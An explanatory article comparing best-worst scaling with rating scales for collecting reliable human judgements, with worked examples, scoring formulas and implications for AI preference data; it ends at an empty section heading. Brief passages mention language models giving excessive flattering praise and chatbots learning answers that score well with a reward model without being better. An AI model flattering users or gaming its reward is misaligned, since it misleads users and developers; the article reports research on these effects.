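# Best-worst scaling and rating scales: how to collect reliable human judgements, and what follows for AI preference data

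## What does each method ask a person to do?

Best-worst scaling (BWS) is a method for measuring properties that no instrument can measure, such as how angry a message sounds or how helpful an answer is. A person sees a few items together and picks the one with the most of the property and the one with the least. A researcher then calculates a score for every item from many such picks. With a rating scale, the more familiar method, a person gives each item a number or a category. Market researchers, health economists and computational linguists have used both. AI developers face the same choice, since they train chatbots partly on human judgements of which answers are better.

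Suppose someone asks a chatbot why bread dough has to rest. The chatbot produces four answers, A, B, C and D, and a reader has to judge how helpful they are. With a rating scale from 1 to 9, the reader makes four decisions, scoring each answer separately and giving A an 8, B a 7, C a 6 and D a 3. With best-worst scaling, the reader compares all four answers side by side and makes two decisions, choosing A as the most helpful and D as the least, without giving any scores.

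Picking the best and the worst of four items settles five of the six pairs they form. If A is the best and D is the worst, then A beats B, C and D, and B and C both beat D. Only the order of B and C remains unknown. Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez (2017), in *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity*, use the same count to explain why best-worst questions about four items are so efficient.

Researchers call the set of items in one question a tuple. In a tuple of n items, picking the best and the worst settles 2n − 3 of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs, because the best beats n − 1 others, the worst loses to n − 1 others, and both counts include the pair of best and worst. With three items that is every pair, and with five it is seven out of ten. With ten it is only 17 out of 45, and the person has to read all ten items. Most researchers use small tuples. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*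 (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) gives four items as the typical size, and *Using best-worst scaling to inform policy decisions in Africa* (Beres, Campoamor and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 5.2 in its review of 35 studies from African countries.

Rating scales come in more varieties. The points can be numbers, as in the bread example, or labels from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The agree-disagree kind is the original Likert scale, though many papers now use that name for any rating scale. Usually several people rate each item and the researcher averages their ratings.

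Both methods ask a person to compare items, though a rating question shows only one. Kiritchenko and Mohammad point out that the rater still has to place that item among others that are out of sight, since nobody can sensibly rate the word "good" below "okay" or above "great". The rater must also decide what a 7 means. People decide this differently, and some keep to one part of the scale whatever the items are (scale region bias). A best-worst question shows the items together and doesn't ask for a number, but the rater has to hold four items in mind at once. It is hard to say which task is more tiring. Kiritchenko and Mohammad considered measuring this but decided it was too difficult, especially with anonymous online workers.

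### Why not compare every pair?

Paired comparison is an older method that also doesn't require people to give numbers. A person sees two items and says which has more of the property, which is equivalent to a best-worst question with a tuple of two. Each question is very simple, but there are many of them. Comparing every pair of N items takes N(N − 1)/2 questions, so the work grows roughly with the square of N. Fifty items take 1,225 questions, and a hundred take 4,950.

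In *An Introduction to the Application of (Case 1) Best-Worst Scaling*, Louviere, Lings and colleagues (2013) wanted to score six weekend destinations near Sydney, which make 15 pairs, and 72 marketing journals, which make 2,556. A survey can cover 15 pairs, but 2,556 is too many. According to Kiritchenko and Mohammad, best-worst scaling usually requires between 1.5N and 2N tuples for a list of N items, so the number of questions grows only in proportion to the length of the list. The table gives the number of questions for one pass through a list, using 2N for best-worst scaling. Its last row uses the number of English words and phrases that Kiritchenko and Mohammad scored in their own experiment.

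| Items to score (N) | Rating scale, one question per item | Paired comparison, every pair | Best-worst scaling, 2N tuples of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 15 | 12 |
| 50 | 50 | 1,225 | 100 |
| 72 | 72 | 2,556 | 144 |
| 3,207 | 3,207 | 5,140,821 | 6,414 |

The best-worst column makes the method look slightly easier than it is, because every question involves reading four items. For 50 items, 100 questions require 400 readings, while rating each item once requires 50. The extra reading adds little work when the items are single words, but much more when they are long chatbot answers.

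Each tuple gives the order of five pairs, so 100 tuples cover at most 500 of the 1,225 pairs. The scoring step compensates for the missing pairs, because each item appears in about eight different tuples and the researcher can count how often it was chosen as best or worst against different items.

With four answers to a single prompt, comparing every pair takes only six questions. One best-worst question leaves a single pair open, the two answers chosen as neither best nor worst. Best-worst scaling therefore needs fewer questions, but the reduction is modest, and the case for using it in that setting has to rest on more than how quickly the number of pairs grows with the number of items.

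### Where the method came from

Paired comparison entered the measurement of opinion in the 1920s. In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), the psychologist L. L. Thurstone reported an experiment with 266 students at the University of Chicago. The students were given 19 offences, from vagrancy to homicide, in all 171 possible pairs, and underlined the more serious offence in each pair. If two seemed equally serious, they had to guess. About 75 percent thought forgery worse than bootlegging. Thurstone used the size of the majority to measure how far apart two offences were in seriousness. If 90 percent of people think one crime worse than another, those two are further apart than a pair that splits people 55 to 45. He could therefore build a scale from simple choices without asking anyone to give a crime a number.

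A few years later, Thurstone noticed that a ranking also contains paired comparisons. *Rank Order as a Psychophysical Method* (1931) tabulates the answers of a person who ranks four items in the order B, D, A, C as though that person had judged all six pairs separately. Answers to a best-worst question are tabulated the same way, but the person doesn't have to rank the middle items.

Jordan Louviere developed best-worst scaling in 1987, while at the University of Alberta. He worked on choice experiments, in which people pick the option they like most from a set, and wondered what would happen if they also picked the one they liked least. In the *Preface* to their textbook on the method, Louviere, Flynn and Marley (2015) reason that people judge extremes more reliably and accurately than what lies between them. The book's opening chapter, *Introduction and overview of the book*, describes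 the first trial. Louviere gave a small made-up task to a doctoral student, Tulin Erdem, who did it and then asked what it was for. He could not explain how it worked, but suspected that a second choice in each question would add useful information, particularly about the options people disliked.

The first published application came in 1992, when Adam Finn and Louviere measured how much the public worried about food safety compared with other issues. Their respondents worried about it very little, which by the textbook's account spared the government an expensive campaign to reassure the public. For the rest of the decade, marketing journals rejected every paper on the method that Louviere and his co-authors sent them. The method spread anyway. Steve Cohen, a market researcher, promoted it at industry conferences from 2003 as a way to avoid differences in how people use rating scales, and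 the company Sawtooth Software built it into a survey product. Health economists took it up after a 2002 conference talk about dental care. Mühlbacher, Kaczynski and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental measurement of preferences in health and healthcare using best-worst scaling*, found 53 health applications from the ten years up to September 2015. By 2024 Beres and colleagues had a database of 623 published studies from all fields, including agriculture, business and transport. Some of these studies call the method MaxDiff, after Louviere's first name for it, "maximum difference scaling". The name is ambiguous because it also refers to one particular theory of how people make the two picks.

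Language researchers began using best-worst scaling in the 2010s. They first used it to study words, asking how similar two word relations are, which sense a word has in a sentence, and how positive a term sounds. In 2017 Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez applied it to whole messages, asking people to judge 7,097 tweets for the intensity of anger, fear, joy or sadness. Researchers still use the method for questions of this kind, now including ones about AI systems. In *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), a study of excessive flattery by language models, people saw four sentences of praise at a time and picked the most and the least intense. The researchers converted the resulting scores to a 1-to-7 scale and used them to check how well language models grade praise on their own.

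All these language studies ask people to choose among whole items, which the textbook calls the object case. In its example, a traveller picks the best and worst from a list of four airlines. Two related methods are also called best-worst scaling. In the profile case, the traveller sees a single ticket and picks its most and least attractive features, such as the direct flight and the $650 fare. In the multi-profile case, the traveller chooses among several tickets that differ in fare, flying time and number of stops, so that the researcher can work out how much each feature counts. Chatbot answers have no set list of features, and people usually judge them whole, so from here on best-worst scaling means the object case.

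### What makes a judgement good enough to use

Reliability is how well a measurement repeats. A bathroom scale is reliable if someone who steps on it three times in a minute gets the same reading each time. To check the reliability of human judgements, researchers can ask the same people again on another day or give the same task to a different group.

Validity is how well a measurement captures what it is meant to measure. Suppose someone estimates how much their neighbours read by counting the books on their shelves. Two people counting will agree almost perfectly, so the count is reliable, but half the books may be presents that nobody has read. Similarly, if readers tend to choose the longest chatbot answer as the most helpful, their scores will be very consistent but will measure length rather than helpfulness.

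Thurstone wrote that he was measuring how serious students judged the offences to be, and that the students could be quite wrong by some objective standard. Kiritchenko and Mohammad make a stronger claim. Since nobody knows the true positivity of a word, they test whether the scores are repeatable, and argue that if independent groups arrive at similar scores, one can be confident that the scores capture the true values. That is a little too strong, because a mistake that everybody shares will repeat too. But if two halves of a crowd produce unrelated scores, those scores cannot be a good measure of anything the crowd has in common.

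Both qualities matter for preference data, the records of which AI outputs people or models judged better. A typical record holds a prompt, two answers and a mark on the better one. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that developers collect these records because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but recognising a good answer is far easier than writing one. Developers use the records to train a reward model, which gives an AI output a number for how good people would judge it to be, and then train the chatbot to produce answers with high numbers. A wrong judgement can do damage at both steps. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how reward models memorise wrong labels and how the later training amplifies the errors, until the chatbot finds answers that score well without being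 any better. In the paper's tests on five public datasets, an automatic checker flagged between 1.4 and 47.8 percent of the labels as suspect. The top figure probably overstates the errors, because this kind of checker flags labels that seem unlikely given the rest of the data, and these can include honest minority opinions. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs and kept 26 million after careful checking by people and language models. Their largest reward model, small by industry standards at 8 billion parameters, beat every earlier open one on seven benchmarks, and their follow-up tests traced the gain to the quality of the pairs as well as the quantity.

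## Why do people use rating scales inconsistently, and what does comparing remove?

Rating an item takes two steps. A reader who rates a chatbot's answer first forms an impression of how helpful it is, and then turns that impression into a number. *Biased and inattentive responding contribute to apparent metacognitive biases in mental health* (Sarna, Dar and Mazor, 2026) describes filling in a questionnaire in the same way. People make mistakes at both steps, but most of the problems specific to rating scales arise at the second, which a best-worst question doesn't require.

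### Habits that don't depend on the item

Psychologists use the term response style for a habit of answering in a certain way whatever the question. Some people favour the two ends of a scale, some keep to the middle, and some tend to agree with any statement. Scale region bias, the tendency to keep to one part of a scale, overlaps with these habits because that part may be the middle, the top or the bottom.

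Baumgartner and Steenkamp (2001), in *Response styles in marketing research*, studied five response styles in large samples of consumers from 11 European Union countries, and found that they distorted both people's scores and the correlations between questionnaires. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas, in *Response Styles in Survey Research*, report two of these correlations. Health consciousness and ethnocentrism had a correlation of 0.28, although there is no obvious reason for the two to be related. When Baumgartner and Steenkamp controlled for response styles, it fell to 0.02, so nearly all of it came from people's tendency to give high numbers on both questionnaires or low numbers on both. The correlation between health consciousness and quality consciousness, which plausibly are related, halved from 0.40 to 0.20.

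Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas cite research that found people's response styles stable over a year, and their tendency to agree stable over four years. These styles also vary with the setting. People agree more and give more extreme answers by telephone than in web surveys, and they choose ratings nearer the middle of the scale when they answer in a second language. A company that hires people in several countries to rate English answers could therefore record differences between the raters that are unrelated to the answers.

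The closest evidence on scale region bias comes from Sarna and colleagues, who reanalysed three large online studies. Participants had filled in mental health questionnaires and rated their confidence in an unrelated task, such as judging which of two boxes held more dots. Those who gave higher ratings on the questionnaires also gave higher confidence ratings, with correlations from 0.19 to 0.31. People with more symptoms might really be more confident, so the researchers compared items with opposite wordings, such as "I feel nervous and restless" and "I feel pleasant". If symptoms and confidence were really linked, confident people would rate one kind of item higher and the other lower. In the study with the strongest correlation, they tended to rate both kinds slightly higher, as they would if they generally favoured high numbers. The correlations are modest, so this habit explains only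 part of people's answers, but it carried over between two very different tasks.

Kutscher and Eid (2024), in *Psychometric benefits of self-chosen rating scales over given rating scales*, cite earlier estimates that between 11 and 60 percent of the people in a sample show some response style. They gave 7,042 online workers a well-being questionnaire twice, once with an assigned scale of four, six or eleven points and once with whichever of the three the person preferred. When people chose their scale, 55 to 58 percent used the categories in the ordinary way, 12 to 15 percent more than with an assigned scale, but a large minority still showed a response style.

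Most of this research concerns people describing themselves, while raters of chatbot answers judge something else. Brown's *Response distortions in self-reported and other-reported measures* treats descriptions of other people as open to distortion too, and the problems with choosing a number don't seem limited to self-description. The habit of agreeing is the least likely to carry over. *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* (Saris, Revilla and colleagues, 2010) cites five decades of research documenting it, but for questions that ask whether people agree with a statement. "How helpful is this answer?" gives raters no statement to agree with. *Patient Satisfaction Measurement* compared the two question formats in a patient survey and found no meaningful sign of the habit even with agree/disagree statements. Average scores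 differed between formats by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, but the format that scored higher on one set of questions scored lower on the other.

### Different readings of the same number

Two people with the same impression and no particular rating habit can still choose different numbers because they understand the scale differently. *Personality traits and academic performance* describes a comparison in which Dutch, English and American people reported similar levels of physical activity, although accelerometers, which record movement, showed that the Dutch and English were much more active than the Americans. People probably judged themselves against what was normal around them. Lira, O'Brien and colleagues (2022) found this problem, which they call reference bias, in self-control questionnaires that researchers use to compare schools. Similarly, a reader who uses the newest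 chatbots every day may give a mediocre score to an answer that somebody else finds remarkable.

Adding verbal labels to a scale doesn't ensure that people interpret it as analysts expect. *Do Survey Response Scales Accurately Measure Customer Intentions?*, from the University of Arkansas, summarises research in which people took "unlikely" to mean a higher probability than analysts might assume, and "likely" to mean a lower one.

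A rating scale can have too few steps or too many. On a three-point scale, a good answer and an excellent one may both get a 3. With many steps, people can no longer tell neighbouring ones apart. Kutscher and Eid, reviewing earlier work, favour four to six categories for most purposes, and note that on longer scales a higher category may not mean more of the property being measured. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas cite a study that found a habit of choosing the middle only on scales with nine or more categories, like the one in the bread example.

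A rater's standards may also shift over time. *Initial elevation bias in subjective reports* (2018) reports four field studies in which people's first ratings of their own states were too high compared with later ones, especially for negative moods and physical symptoms. Anvari, Efendic and colleagues (*Bias in Self-Reports*) point out that this experimental evidence came from American college students. It also comes from repeated surveys, and there is much less evidence on drift within one sitting. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas found two studies in which people agreed with statements more often under mental load, but no proper test of fatigue. Kiritchenko and Mohammad found that people changed some of their ratings when they rated the same word again. Someone who rates two hundred long answers in an afternoon probably becomes stricter or more careless, but how much is unclear.

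### A model of one person's ratings

A simple formula covers all these faults. Let v be an item's latent value, the unobserved amount of the property that it has for the person judging. On any one reading the person perceives this value with some error, e. Let f be the person's own way of turning impressions into numbers. Then

rating = f(v + e)

The only requirement on f is that a stronger impression never gets a lower number. Since a scale has few points, f works like a row of cut-offs, with k − 1 cut-offs for a scale with k options. The person's answer depends on where their impression falls among them. *Self-reported mind wandering reflects executive control and selective attention* uses a model of this kind, which goes back to Thurstone.

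Response styles move the cut-offs between rating categories. *Accounting for response styles in rating data using IRT and IRTree models* (Meiser, Ulitzsch and Henninger, 2026) describes how this happens on a six-point scale. When a person has a middle style, the central categories cover a wider range of impressions, so an impression that would normally get a 2 gets a 3. When a person has an extreme style, the outer categories cover a wider range, so an impression that would normally get a 5 gets a 6. Leniency moves all the cut-offs down, and drift moves them as the person works.

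The table applies three versions of f to the same impressions of the four bread answers, on a scale from 1 to 9.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impression (v + e) | 7.4 | 6.8 | 6.1 | 3.2 |
| Rater who rounds to the nearest number | 7 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Lenient rater, who adds two points first | 9 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Rater who keeps to the middle, halving each distance from 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
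| Best-worst choice of all three | best | | | worst |

The ratings differ a lot, but no rater puts a weaker answer above a stronger one. If A makes a stronger impression than B, any f that meets the requirement gives A a number at least as high as B's. It can create ties, as it does here between A and B, but it cannot change which item is highest or lowest. A person who answers a best-worst question chooses directly from their impressions, so leniency, a preference for the middle and steps of the wrong size don't affect the choice. The researcher doesn't need to know what f looks like, or whether it changed between Monday and Friday.

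*Bayesian Thurstonian IRT Modeling* expresses the same idea in terms of differences. A person places one item above another when the first item's perceived value minus the second's is positive, so anything that raises both values equally cancels out.

The argument assumes that f is the same for every item in the question. If a reader is lenient only towards answers written in a friendly tone, that leniency is part of the reader's impression of those answers, and comparing answers won't remove it.

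### What comparing leaves in place

The error e remains in a comparison. Suppose A has a latent value of 7 and B has 6.5, and the errors on each are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between the two impressions has a standard deviation of about 1.41, so the reader will prefer the worse answer about 36 percent of the time. More judgements reduce this random error, but they don't remove a mistake that most readers share, such as favouring long answers.

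People also differ in what they want. A beginner may find the shortest explanation of resting dough the most helpful, while a professional baker prefers the one that discusses gluten. Their latent values differ, and both may answer without error. If each makes only one choice, a researcher can't tell whether their tastes differ or one of them misread an answer.

Inattention distorts the results of both methods, but in different ways. Sarna and colleagues give the example of a rare symptom that 10 percent of attentive people report. Someone who clicks at random on a five-point scale will report it 80 percent of the time, because four of the five options count as having it. Careless raters therefore raise the average for such an item. In a best-worst question, random clicks are equally likely to pick any item as best or worst, so they pull all the scores closer together without favouring one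 item.

That is true only if the clicks are random. A person in a hurry may always choose the first answer on the screen as best and the last as worst, and even a careful reader may remember the last answer more clearly than the first. Comparing doesn't remove these effects and can make them worse, because a rating question that shows one item has no first or last position. Researchers usually shuffle the order for each reader, which keeps position from favouring any particular item, but position still adds noise.

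### When leniency reverses an average

How much a lenient rater distorts the results depends on which rater scores which answers. Suppose answer A has a latent value of 7 and answer B has a latent value of 6. A lenient rater adds two points to every score, a strict rater subtracts one, and there is no other error.

| | A (latent value 7) | B (latent value 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater | 9 | 8 |
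| Strict rater | 6 | 5 |

If the lenient rater reads only B and the strict rater reads only A, B gets an 8 and A gets a 6, so the worse answer scores two points higher. Adding raters doesn't help if all of B's raters are lenient and all of A's are strict, because the averages will still be 8 and 6. But both the lenient and the strict rater would say A is better if they saw the two answers together.

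If each rater rates both answers, A averages 7.5 and B averages 6.5. Both averages are half a point too high, but the gap between them is correct. A rater's constant leniency cancels out whenever the same people rate every item. It also cancels out when a researcher compares two answers using only ratings from the same person, such as 9 against 8 or 6 against 5.

Inconsistent use of the scale does the most damage when different people rate different items, which is common in large projects because nobody can read everything. Assigning items at random helps, but the error shrinks slowly as raters are added. If raters' leniency is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and each answer gets three raters of its own, leniency alone will reverse a true difference of one point about 21 percent of the time. With thirty raters for each answer, that falls to about one time in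 200, but few projects can pay thirty people to read each answer.

When developers collect AI preference data, one person often sees all the answers to a prompt. If that person rates all four bread answers and the developer uses only the order of the ratings, ties are still a problem, but the rater's leniency has no effect. Best-worst scaling therefore has much less to correct here than when different people rate separate items.

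Even when everyone rates everything, averaging can also let one person outweigh several others. Suppose three readers slightly prefer B and each give it a 6 and A a 5, while a fourth gives A a 9 and B a 1. The averages are 6 for A and 4.75 for B, so A comes out ahead although three of the four readers prefer B. If the fourth reader just tends to give more extreme ratings, this result is misleading. But if the fourth reader noticed a dangerous mistake in B, the large gap is useful information that a simple choice between A and B would have lost.

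### Correcting the ratings instead

Researchers can also keep the ratings and correct for raters' personal habits afterwards. The simplest way is to standardise each rater's scores by subtracting that rater's average and, usually, dividing by that rater's standard deviation. *Advancing Research on Racial–Ethnic Health Disparities* lists standardised scores among the suggested remedies for response styles, together with scales that have no midpoint.

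In the example above, suppose each rater has also rated many other answers with an average latent value of 6. The lenient rater's average will be 8 and the strict rater's 5. Subtracting each rater's average gives B a score of 0 and A a score of 1, which restores the true gap. Dividing by each rater's standard deviation would also reduce the influence of the rater who favors extreme scores.

The correction works only if the raters judged similar material. If the other answers given to the strict rater were better, with an average latent value of 7, that rater's average score would be 6. A would then score 0, the same as B, because standardising cannot distinguish a strict rater with good answers from a more generous one with ordinary answers. Standardising also needs enough ratings from each person to give a stable average, and it doesn't correct for drift or steps of unequal size.

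*Rating norms should be calculated from cumulative link mixed effects models* recommends a statistical model that estimates the items' positions and the raters' habits together, treating the answers as ordered categories instead of exact quantities. Its simulations and reanalysis of existing data show that plain averages can distort the distances between items even when the order is right, and that the model separates the items' scores from the raters' biases. The model can only do this when raters have some items in common. If the lenient rater has read only B and given it an 8, and the strict rater has read only A and given it a 6, no model can determine from those scores whether B is better or its rater was more lenient.

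*A solution to the pervasive problem of response bias in self-reports* (Grimmond, Brown and Hawkins, 2025) presents a model that also draws on Thurstone's ideas and separates a person's response bias from the state that a questionnaire is meant to measure. Earlier methods often required researchers to specify in advance which response styles to look for. This model identifies the biases from the data and needs no assumptions beyond those that researchers already make when they design a rating scale. Grimmond and colleagues report that it estimated how people's states are related more precisely than the usual scoring did. It also showed that certain states go together with particular response biases, which earlier analyses had missed.

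That last finding makes correction more useful but also riskier. Kutscher and Eid note that response styles usually do little harm when they are unrelated to the property being measured. When the two are related, ignoring the style distorts the results, but a careless correction may also remove part of the property. Meiser and colleagues fitted their models to 477 people's ratings of their own thinking skills and found only small correlations between styles and skills, so the size of the problem probably depends on what is being measured. Grimmond and colleagues also set out to score the people answering, whereas the goal with preference data is to score the answers being rated, and the raters' habits are a nuisance. The same approach should work there in principle, but a test on questionnaires doesn't show how well.

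The available corrections don't always give the same results either. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas describe a comparison of two ways of measuring the agreeing style in the same people. The two methods produced similar averages but correlated only weakly, so they differed on who had the habit. *Detection and Correction of Likert Scale Multiplicative Response-Style Bias* (Oldenburg, 2024) tested a fairly simple model on simulated data in which people varied in how much of the scale they used. The model removed the resulting bias only "to some extent".

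Kreitchmann, Abad and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling for Response Biases in Self-Report Scales*, tested both correcting ratings and replacing them with comparisons. Psychology students in Madrid (558 after exclusions) first rated sixty statements about personality, then saw the same statements in thirty pairs and chose the one in each pair that described them better. The uncorrected ratings had the weakest evidence of validity, partly because they reflected people's wish to look good. Correcting them with a model helped, and the corrected scores for openness followed university entrance grades more closely than the uncorrected scores did, and much more closely than the scores from the pairs. But the correction also seemed to remove some genuine agreeableness. The pairs avoided that problem, and their scores for conscientiousness were related to grades about as strongly as in earlier research.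 However, the scores from the pairs were considerably less reliable, because thirty choices record less information than sixty ratings, and the researchers concluded that they would have needed more pairs. A best-worst question records more than a single pair does, so it should lose less reliability.

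## How do best and worst picks become fine-grained scores?

Best-worst scores come from counting how often people pick each item as best or worst, and the counts are fair only if the researcher has carefully planned which items appear together.

### Building the tuples

Every item should appear equally often and with a variety of other items. For N terms, Kiritchenko and Mohammad drew 2N tuples of four at random, but made sure that each term appeared in eight different tuples. Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez consider 2N enough for reliable scores, citing earlier experiments. With 1.5N tuples of four, each item appears six times, and with N tuples, four times. *Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions* used only N, or 50 questions for 50 items. Mohammad offers free scripts that generate the tuples and score the answers in *Best-Worst Scaling aka Maximum Difference Scaling (MaxDiff)*.

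For a short list, a balanced incomplete block design works better than drawing items at random. Every item appears equally often, and so does every pair of items. Louviere and colleagues scored their six weekend destinations with ten questions of three, in which each destination appeared five times, twice with each of the others. They justify the balance on statistical grounds and also on psychological ones, because people who keep seeing one item may guess that the survey is really about that item and answer differently.

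Balanced designs don't exist for every length of list, and long lists need more questions than one person will answer. For the marketing journals, Louviere and colleagues combined two designs. They drew up 72 sets of nine journals, then used each set to make 12 questions of three journals each, so that every pair in the set appeared together once. This made 864 questions, but each academic answered only the 12 from one set.

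The questions also need to link every item to every other, directly or through other items. Hollis and Westbury (2018) give an example in *When is best-worst best?*, using words that people judge for pleasantness. One question contains "mold", "love", "soup" and "phone", and another contains "bladder", "balloon", "phone" and "glasses". "Love" and "balloon" never appear together, but both appear with "phone", which gives some information about how they compare. If no item connected the two groups, the best word in each would get a top score even if one group contained nothing pleasant. Answers to different chatbot prompts have this problem. The best answer about bread dough and the best answer about tax law may both score 1 even though nobody has compared them.

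Planners may also balance the positions of items on the screen. *Most Important Factors for Deciding Rehabilitation Provision for Severe Stroke Survivors*, a plan for a survey about 23 factors, lists this as a design criterion. Researchers disagree on how much position matters. Louviere and colleagues have seen it make little difference in their own surveys, while Campbell and Erdem (2015), in *Position Bias in Best-worst Scaling Surveys*, recommend estimating the effect of each position as part of the scoring model.

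### Collecting the picks

People judge single words quickly. Hollis and Westbury paid online workers to judge words four at a time, and a page of 20 questions took about a minute. But roughly 30 percent of the workers failed the built-in checks, and the researchers had to replace their answers.

To find careless participants in the laboratory, the researchers in the same study scored the words from everybody's picks, then calculated how often each person's picks agreed with those scores. Someone who picks at random should agree about half the time. The typical participant agreed 97 percent of the time, and the three people whose data they removed agreed between 50 and 53 percent of the time. Kiritchenko and Mohammad answered a small share of the questions themselves and rejected any worker who matched fewer than 70 percent of their answers. Both checks assume that attentive people mostly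 agree. They do agree about whether "love" is more pleasant than "mold", but when people judge chatbot answers, the same checks could remove careful readers who have unusual tastes.

### Counting best and worst

The usual score for an item is its best-minus-worst score. If an answer appears eight times and readers pick it as best five times and as worst once, its score is

s = (5 − 1) / 8 = 0.5

An item that readers always pick as best gets 1, and one that they always pick as worst gets −1.

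Dividing by the number of appearances also corrects for small imbalances in the design. In the journal survey, some sets of journals happened to get more respondents than others, so Louviere and colleagues gave less weight to picks for journals that had appeared more often, which has the same effect as dividing by appearances.

Some researchers convert s with a further formula, the analytical closed-form solution:

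log((1 + s) / (1 − s))

For s = 0.5 this is log 3, or about 1.10. The formula makes sense if we treat each appearance as a contest, with a best pick counting as a win, a worst pick as a loss, and an appearance with neither as half a win and half a loss. The answer in the example then has six wins and two losses, so its odds of winning are 3 to 1, and the closed-form score is the logarithm of those odds.

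The conversion keeps the items in the same order but spreads out the ends of the scale. Moving from 0 to 0.25 on the simple score adds 0.51 to the closed-form score, while moving from 0.5 to 0.75 adds 0.85. That seems reasonable, since an item that already wins most of its contests has to improve a lot to win nearly all of them. The formula breaks down for an item that everybody always picks as best, because it gives that item an infinite score. *A formal and empirical comparison of two score measures for best–worst scaling* (Marley, Islam and Hawkins, 2016) compared the two scores on several datasets and found that the closed form fitted people's combined choices better.

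Both scores are relative to the list, so the least offensive word on a list gets a low offensiveness score even if every word on it is very offensive. For this reason, when Sulpizio, Günther and colleagues (2024) collected judgements of swear words and other taboo words in 17 countries for *Taboo language across the globe*, they added one ordinary word for every two taboo words. They still warn against comparing scores directly between languages, because each language had its own list.

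### Why three outcomes give a fine scale

An item can be picked as best, worst or neither in any one question. Over eight appearances, its best picks minus its worst picks can be any whole number from −8 to 8, which gives 17 possible scores. In Kiritchenko and Mohammad's experiment, ten people answered every question, so each term was judged 80 times and had 161 possible scores.

These steps are informative because each item appears with many different items. Suppose an answer is better than 80 percent of a long list, and readers never make mistakes. In a random tuple of four, they would pick it as best about 51 percent of the time, when the other three are all worse (0.8³), and as worst about 1 percent of the time, when the other three are all better (0.2³). Its expected score is the difference between these rates, 0.50, compared with 0.73 for an answer better than 90 percent of the list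 and 0 for one exactly in the middle.

If readers never made mistakes or disagreed, however, the scores would depend only on the order of the items. When every reader prefers A to B, we can't tell from the picks whether A is slightly better or much better. Mistakes and disagreements provide that information, as the size of the majority did in Thurstone's study of crimes. Louviere and colleagues point out that the theory behind best-worst scaling requires people to make errors, because the distances between items couldn't be estimated otherwise.

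This matters when there are only four answers to a prompt. They form a single tuple, so every reader compares each answer with the same three others, and one reader's picks give scores of 1, 0, 0 and −1. The scores can become finer only if more readers are added and they disagree. Even with more questions, one person's counts are coarse. In an example from Louviere and colleagues, one respondent's answers about the six destinations give the middle two the same score.

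An item's score also depends on which other items chance puts in its tuples. A middling item will score too low if the others are unusually strong, and too high if they are weak. For an item exactly in the middle of a long list, eight random tuples of four give a score with a standard deviation of about 0.18, even if readers make no mistakes. Asking more people the same eight questions doesn't reduce this error.

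That casts some doubt on Kiritchenko and Mohammad's finding that N, 1.5N and 2N tuples give equally reliable scores when the total number of answers is the same. They measured reliability by randomly splitting each tuple's answers in half and comparing the scores from the two halves. An item that happened to be grouped with high-scoring items would score too low in both halves, so this comparison could not reveal the error. With a fixed number of answers, it is probably better to ask about more tuples than to ask more people about the same ones. Hollis and Westbury did this with their 1,040 words. No two words appeared together more than once, and every participant saw different tuples.

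### The maxdiff model

A model of how people choose can correct an item's score for the other items it was shown with. Marley and Louviere (2005) developed the theory of three overlapping classes of such models in *Some probabilistic models of best, worst, and best–worst choices*. The best known is the maxdiff model, in which a person considers every way of naming one item best and another worst, and picks the pair with the largest perceived difference. Four items make 12 such pairs, because choosing A as best and B as worst is different from choosing the reverse.

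Let v(x) be the latent value of item x. The perceived difference between x and y is v(x) − v(y) plus a random error. The model assumes that the errors are independent and follow the extreme value distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve that economists use because it leads to simple formulas. The chance of picking x as best and y as worst is then

P(x best, y worst) = exp(v(x) − v(y)) / sum of exp(v(r) − v(s)) over all ordered pairs r, s in the tuple

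The formula is easier to use with exponentiated latent values. If b(x) = exp(v(x)), then exp(v(x) − v(y)) is the ratio b(x)/b(y), and the probability of choosing a pair is its ratio divided by the sum of the ratios for all possible pairs. Marley, Flynn and Louviere (2008) define the model in this form in *Probabilistic Models of Set-Dependent and Attribute-Level Best-Worst Choice*.

Suppose the four bread answers have exponentiated latent values of 4, 2, 1 and 0.5. The table shows the ratio for every possible pair of picks.

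| Picked as best | A worst | B worst | C worst | D worst | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (4) | – | 2 | 4 | 8 | 14 |
| B (2) | 0.5 | – | 2 | 4 | 6.5 |
| C (1) | 0.25 | 0.5 | – | 2 | 2.75 |
| D (0.5) | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | – | 0.875 |
| Total | 0.875 | 2.75 | 6.5 | 14 | 24.125 |

The most likely answer is A as best and D as worst, with a chance of 8/24.125, or about 0.33, so about two readers in three will give a different answer. The opposite answer, D as best and A as worst, has a chance of 0.125/24.125, or about one in 190. Adding up rows and columns gives the expected scores. Readers pick A as best 58 percent of the time and as worst 4 percent of the time, so its expected best-minus-worst score is 0.54. B's is 0.16, C's is −0.16 and D's is −0.54.

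The researcher has the picks and wants the latent values, so a computer searches for the values that make the recorded picks most probable. The probability of all the picks together is the product of their individual probabilities, which can be written as one fraction. Each best pick adds the item's latent value to the exponent on top of the fraction, and each worst pick subtracts it. The picks therefore affect the top only through each item's number of best picks minus its number of worst picks, while the bottom depends only on which items were shown together. Louviere and colleagues conclude that these simple counts contain all the information the model can use, and that a researcher may as well use them directly.

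That advice is safe when the design is balanced. When it isn't, the counts still contain everything the model uses from the picks, but what an answer's count implies about its value depends on which answers it appeared with. For example, an answer with an exponentiated value of 1 has an expected score of −0.6 if it always appears with three answers worth 4, and 0.6 if it always appears with three answers worth 0.25. The model can give the answer the same latent value in both cases, because it chooses values whose predicted counts match the recorded ones, and those predictions account for the other answers in each tuple. This works only if other tuples link the strong answers to the weak ones.

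### Do people really choose this way?

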